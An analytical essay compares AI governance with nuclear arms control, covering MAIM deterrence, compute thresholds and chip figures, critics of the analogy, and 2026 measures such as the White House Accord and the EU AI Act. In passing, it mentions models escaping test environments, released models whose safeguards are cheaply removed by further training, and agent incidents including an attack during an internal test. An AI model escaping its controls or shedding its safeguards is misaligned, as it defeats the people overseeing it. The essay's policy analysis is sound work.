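MAIM is less stable than nuclear deterrence. A country with missiles hidden in submarines can wait, because it can still retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM the threat works only if a state acts before its rival succeeds, so doubtful evidence becomes a reason to strike early. The evidence would often be doubtful, since the same data centre can train a medical model or a weapon. Petrov could distrust a satellite warning because a real attack would soon have appeared on other sensors, but an official who suspected a hidden superintelligence project might never get a second check.

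### Are chips like uranium?

All four plans depend on monitoring compute, because inspectors cannot track ideas. The consultants of 1946 thought atomic energy could be controlled because it needed uranium. Chips are a better point of control than uranium in some respects and a much worse one in others.

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Uranium ore is fairly common, but enriching it or making plutonium is slow and expensive | The raw materials are common, but the factories are among the most complex ever built |
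| Suppliers | About a dozen countries can enrich uranium | One Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company makes most of the best chips |
| Detection | Radiation, and particles that enrichment leaves behind | Heat and electricity use at large sites, very little at small ones |
| Civilian use | Mainly power, medicine and research | Nearly every industry |
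| Copying the finished product | Each bomb needs its own material | Anyone with a trained model can copy it in hours |
| Amount needed | Physics sets it, and it has changed little since 1945 | It falls quickly as methods improve |

The factors in the first two rows favour control. Chip production is more concentrated than uranium enrichment, and the United States has used this concentration since October 2022 to restrict China's access to its best chips. Concentration also creates a danger with no close nuclear parallel. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that countries relying on Taiwan for chips would face crippling disruption if tensions there escalated.

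Detection depends mostly on size. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) pointed out that large movements of reactors, fuel and centrifuges across borders are fairly easy to notice, unlike a box of chips. But a government would struggle to hide the biggest training runs from its rivals, because they need so many chips and so much electricity. Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, the H100, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice a training run might use 40% of that. A run of 10^26 operations, the level at which California's law on powerful models begins to apply, would then need about 2.9 million chip-days. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips and, with cooling and other equipment, some 45 megawatts, roughly the electricity used by 37,000 American homes.

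The problem is that developers will need less compute each year to reach the same performance. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, plausibly every five to 14. At the central rate, the requirement falls by a factor of 64 in four years, so 500 chips could do the work of 32,000. Even at the slow end of the range, about 3,000 chips would be enough, and at the fast end about 40.

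This also explains why Yudkowsky and Soares chose a limit as low as eight chips. Eight chips would need almost a thousand years to finish the run of 10^26 operations. But if the computation required kept halving every eight months, after eight years the same chips could do equivalent work in about three months. Few trends last that long unchanged, and improvements often come from experiments that use many chips. Still, a limit has to fall over time to hold back the same capability, which means inspecting more and more people. Nuclear controls have faced a weaker version of this problem. Centrifuge plants are smaller and use far less electricity than the diffusion plants of the 1940s, but a bomb still needs kilograms of uranium or plutonium.

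The ease of copying a model weakens the comparison even more. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and can be sent over an ordinary fast internet connection in a little over two hours. Thirteen H100s have enough memory to run it. Anyone who steals or otherwise obtains the finished model therefore doesn't need the 32,000 chips that trained it. The Bulletin also notes that once a developer has released a model openly, very little can stop its spread, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little more training.

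That leaves compute controls with two uses. They can restrict who trains the most powerful new models, which gives others time to build defences. They also limit how many copies someone can run at once, since tens of thousands of agents like those in OpenAI's July test need far more than thirteen chips. They cannot permanently stop people from getting a capability. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz reviews, thinks inspectors could make verifying an AI treaty no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already handled, provided that governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. His argument is convincing for large training runs, but it does little to address stolen models, which a treaty that relied on compute alone would miss.

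### What the comparison can still teach

Zaidi and Dafoe drew up a list of differences before offering any lessons from 1946. Besides noting that companies build most AI and that it was already valuable in 2021, they argued that:

- AI is cheaper to enter and more openly shared than early nuclear technology, whose details governments guarded.
- Its dangers are harder to picture. Anyone can understand a bomb, but the ways an AI could cause an accident are subtle, or sound fantastic.
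- Accidents are harder to prevent, because a bomb or power plant is not a complex system that adapts.
- Other countries can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments on their own, and controlling the nuclear supply chain disrupts less industry.
- A country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack gains little from more. AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful.

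The planners of 1946 also worked in different circumstances, having just lived through a catastrophic war and seen two cities destroyed. But Zaidi and Dafoe thought the great powers of 2021 knew more about each other and had less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946.

Some of this list is out of date. The strongest models are now company secrets, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept their most capable systems from the general public for part of 2026. The agent incidents have also made one danger easier to imagine. The last difference matters most for MAIM and for any treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cap their missiles partly because each already had enough. If a lead in AI keeps bringing advantages, neither side will reach a point where it is comfortable stopping. Some writers expect the lead to be decisive. Modern War Institute's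 *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs.

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI, and she defends the comparison. She argues that it is useful in three ways even where the technologies differ. It supplies concepts such as deterrence and stability, which make it easier to say exactly how AI competition differs from the Cold War. People can also learn from it what will fail. Finally, it makes bold ideas respectable, because nobody can call an international plan for chips unthinkable when great powers once discussed handing their uranium to an international body.

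She is right that a difference can be informative. In one study she describes, Boudreaux and colleagues ask why the NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed. They argue that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. The United States and China do not yet share an idea of what stability in AI would mean, so a treaty modelled on the NPT may be premature. In another study, Stafford and colleagues analyse arms races and patent races together and find that spending more on safety can raise the total risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

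Hatz's defence is a weaker answer to people who object to copying nuclear institutions, since most of them would accept that history offers warnings. Her sample also favours her view. She included only work that uses a nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, and left out work that discusses the comparison without engaging closely with such a case. Scholars who think the comparison is useless would seldom write a paper that qualified. Her findings show how people use nuclear history, but they cannot show how often it misleads them.

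Her review also covers a less dramatic precedent, the regulation of nuclear power stations. Several of the studies propose that AI developers demonstrate in advance that certain risks are below a set level, as nuclear plant operators must, instead of leaving regulators to prove danger. Others draw on nuclear liability law, which makes operators responsible for accidents and requires insurance, and on compulsory reporting of near misses. None of this needs a treaty or a scarce material, but someone has to measure the risk, and engineers can estimate how often a pump fails far better than anyone can estimate whether a new model will escape its test environment.

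### The critics

Horowitz and Kahn reject the non-proliferation model on two main grounds. In the AI Frontiers essay, they argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, not itself a weapon, and that even armed forces will use it mostly for things like decision support. They also argue that AI is less "excludable", meaning harder to keep people from getting, because it has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, though they treat computing power as the nearest thing. Judging by the numbers above, their second point is too strong for the largest training runs today but will probably become truer every year. Their first point is a serious objection to any general ban on AI. It has less force against the Statement on Superintelligence, which concerns one hypothetical kind of system and would leave decision support alone, much as bans on cloned children left stem cell research legal.

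Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an essay for War on the Rocks, accepts the nuclear comparison only in part. She agrees that it shows the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model that others might use to make a biological weapon or attack vital infrastructure. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while company heads answer to investors.

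Her second subject is custody. American nuclear doctrine uses the word "surety" for keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Nuclear states lock up their weapons and guard them with soldiers, while AI companies make money by spreading their product quickly to as many users as possible. She argues that advanced models should be kept under the same custody as nuclear weapons if they are as dangerous as some experts claim, but she doubts that this is still possible. She asks for stricter test environments, delays before the release of more capable models, limits on AI that improves itself, and rules that bind every company.

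The contrast in command is less sharp than Gibbons suggests. Impeachment takes weeks, and a president might have only minutes to decide on a launch, so the formal checks would do little in the case that matters most. A government could review an AI release for a month without leaving the country open to attack, which makes outside approval more practical for AI than for a nuclear launch. Her point about custody is sounder, and one of her examples shows that government control does not guarantee caution either. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, the Department of Defense labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which courts have found unlawful.

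She also distrusts talk of a new Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on that scale to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the competition "Manhattan Project 2". The original project is a poor argument for racing, because the German programme it was meant to beat had nearly stopped.

The Foreign Affairs essay criticises the nuclear record itself, arguing that superpower pressure often did more than institutions to stop the bomb's spread. Taiwan and South Korea gave up weapons programmes under American pressure, and Switzerland dropped its own because of the cost. France and China, two of the five nuclear powers the NPT recognises, did not join it until 1992. Luck also helped prevent nuclear war, as the submarine incident of 1962 shows. The essay adds that no AI disaster has yet affected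 public opinion as Hiroshima did, and that the 2026 incidents were too remote from daily life to sustain political pressure for long.

This is a good warning against assuming that an agency like the IAEA would work by itself, but a weaker case against international control. If pressure from two superpowers was a large part of why nuclear controls worked, an agreement between Washington and Beijing might be similarly effective for AI, since most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China. Such an agreement would be hard to reach. McNamara, in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that people are turning to arms control for ideas about AI just as several of the nuclear treaties have collapsed. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent and should come before attempts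 at international frameworks. The measures adopted so far support their view, because only domestic and European laws are binding.

### What governments and companies have agreed

| Measure | Does it bind? | Can anyone check? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI (promised September 2026) | No, each company can withdraw | Partly, since the company controls access and what is published |
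| White House Accord (September 2026) | No | Outside auditors, but with no legal penalty |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | No | No |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI models | Yes, with fines | Yes, the European Commission can demand documents and test models |
| California's law (2026) and New York's (2027) | Yes, with modest fines | Partly, mainly through the companies' own reports |

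Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one a company can take alone, without waiting for others. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match the commitment, and Musk endorsed the essay, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. METR's November reports on Anthropic show both the value and the limits of independent evaluation, because the evaluators saw evidence that the public still cannot see.

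In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth compares AI companies, and the two AI superpowers, to players in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. Players who meet repeatedly can come to cooperate, and Kluth thinks the Cold War stabilised in this way. He doubts that AI rivalry will, because the technology changes so fast.

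His doubt depends on how likely the competition is to continue and how quickly cheating is detected, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that two companies each gain 3 points a year while both go slowly. If one cheats, it gains 5 that year, after which both race and gain 1 a year each. Let *w* be the chance that the competition is still open the following year. A company can expect a total of 3/(1 − *w*) points from cooperating and 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*) from cheating, so cooperating is at least as good if *w* is at least one half. A company that thinks the next model will settle the competition has a low *w* and will cheat. If the other company takes two years to notice, *w* has to be at least 0.71. Quick detection therefore makes a pact easier to keep, even if the only penalty for cheating is that the other company stops cooperating.

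President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. He has said, "Whoever wins AI wins". But on 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors could still matter if they published their findings, since investors and customers would read them. Trump later put Jay Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". He has also signed an order asking some companies to let the government review powerful new models for 30 days before release. The Free Press describes it as a scaled-back version of an order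 planned for the month before.

The agreement with China is more limited. After a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing's statement called the dialogue the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. In Shenzhen in November, the two leaders added their understanding about keeping people involved in military decisions. Neither side accepted limits on its companies, and neither can inspect the other. The incident channel could still be useful. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by mistake, both governments would want Beijing to know quickly that it was not an attack. The nuclear risk reduction centres have served the same purpose without inspectors.

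European law goes much further. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document them. Makers of the most powerful models, which the law presumes to include those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

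The EU has power over American and Chinese companies only when they sell in Europe. A company can withhold a model from Europeans, or use it only inside its own offices, where the Commission would have much less power over it. The July attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test.

California's AI law took effect in January 2026. Large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which gives the state a source of information that the company does not control. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies.

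New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states rely mainly on what companies tell them, and neither sends inspectors into data centres. Their laws may not last, because Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and a federal law could override them. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. These would let one regulator do the checking, but they could be weaker than the state rules they replace.
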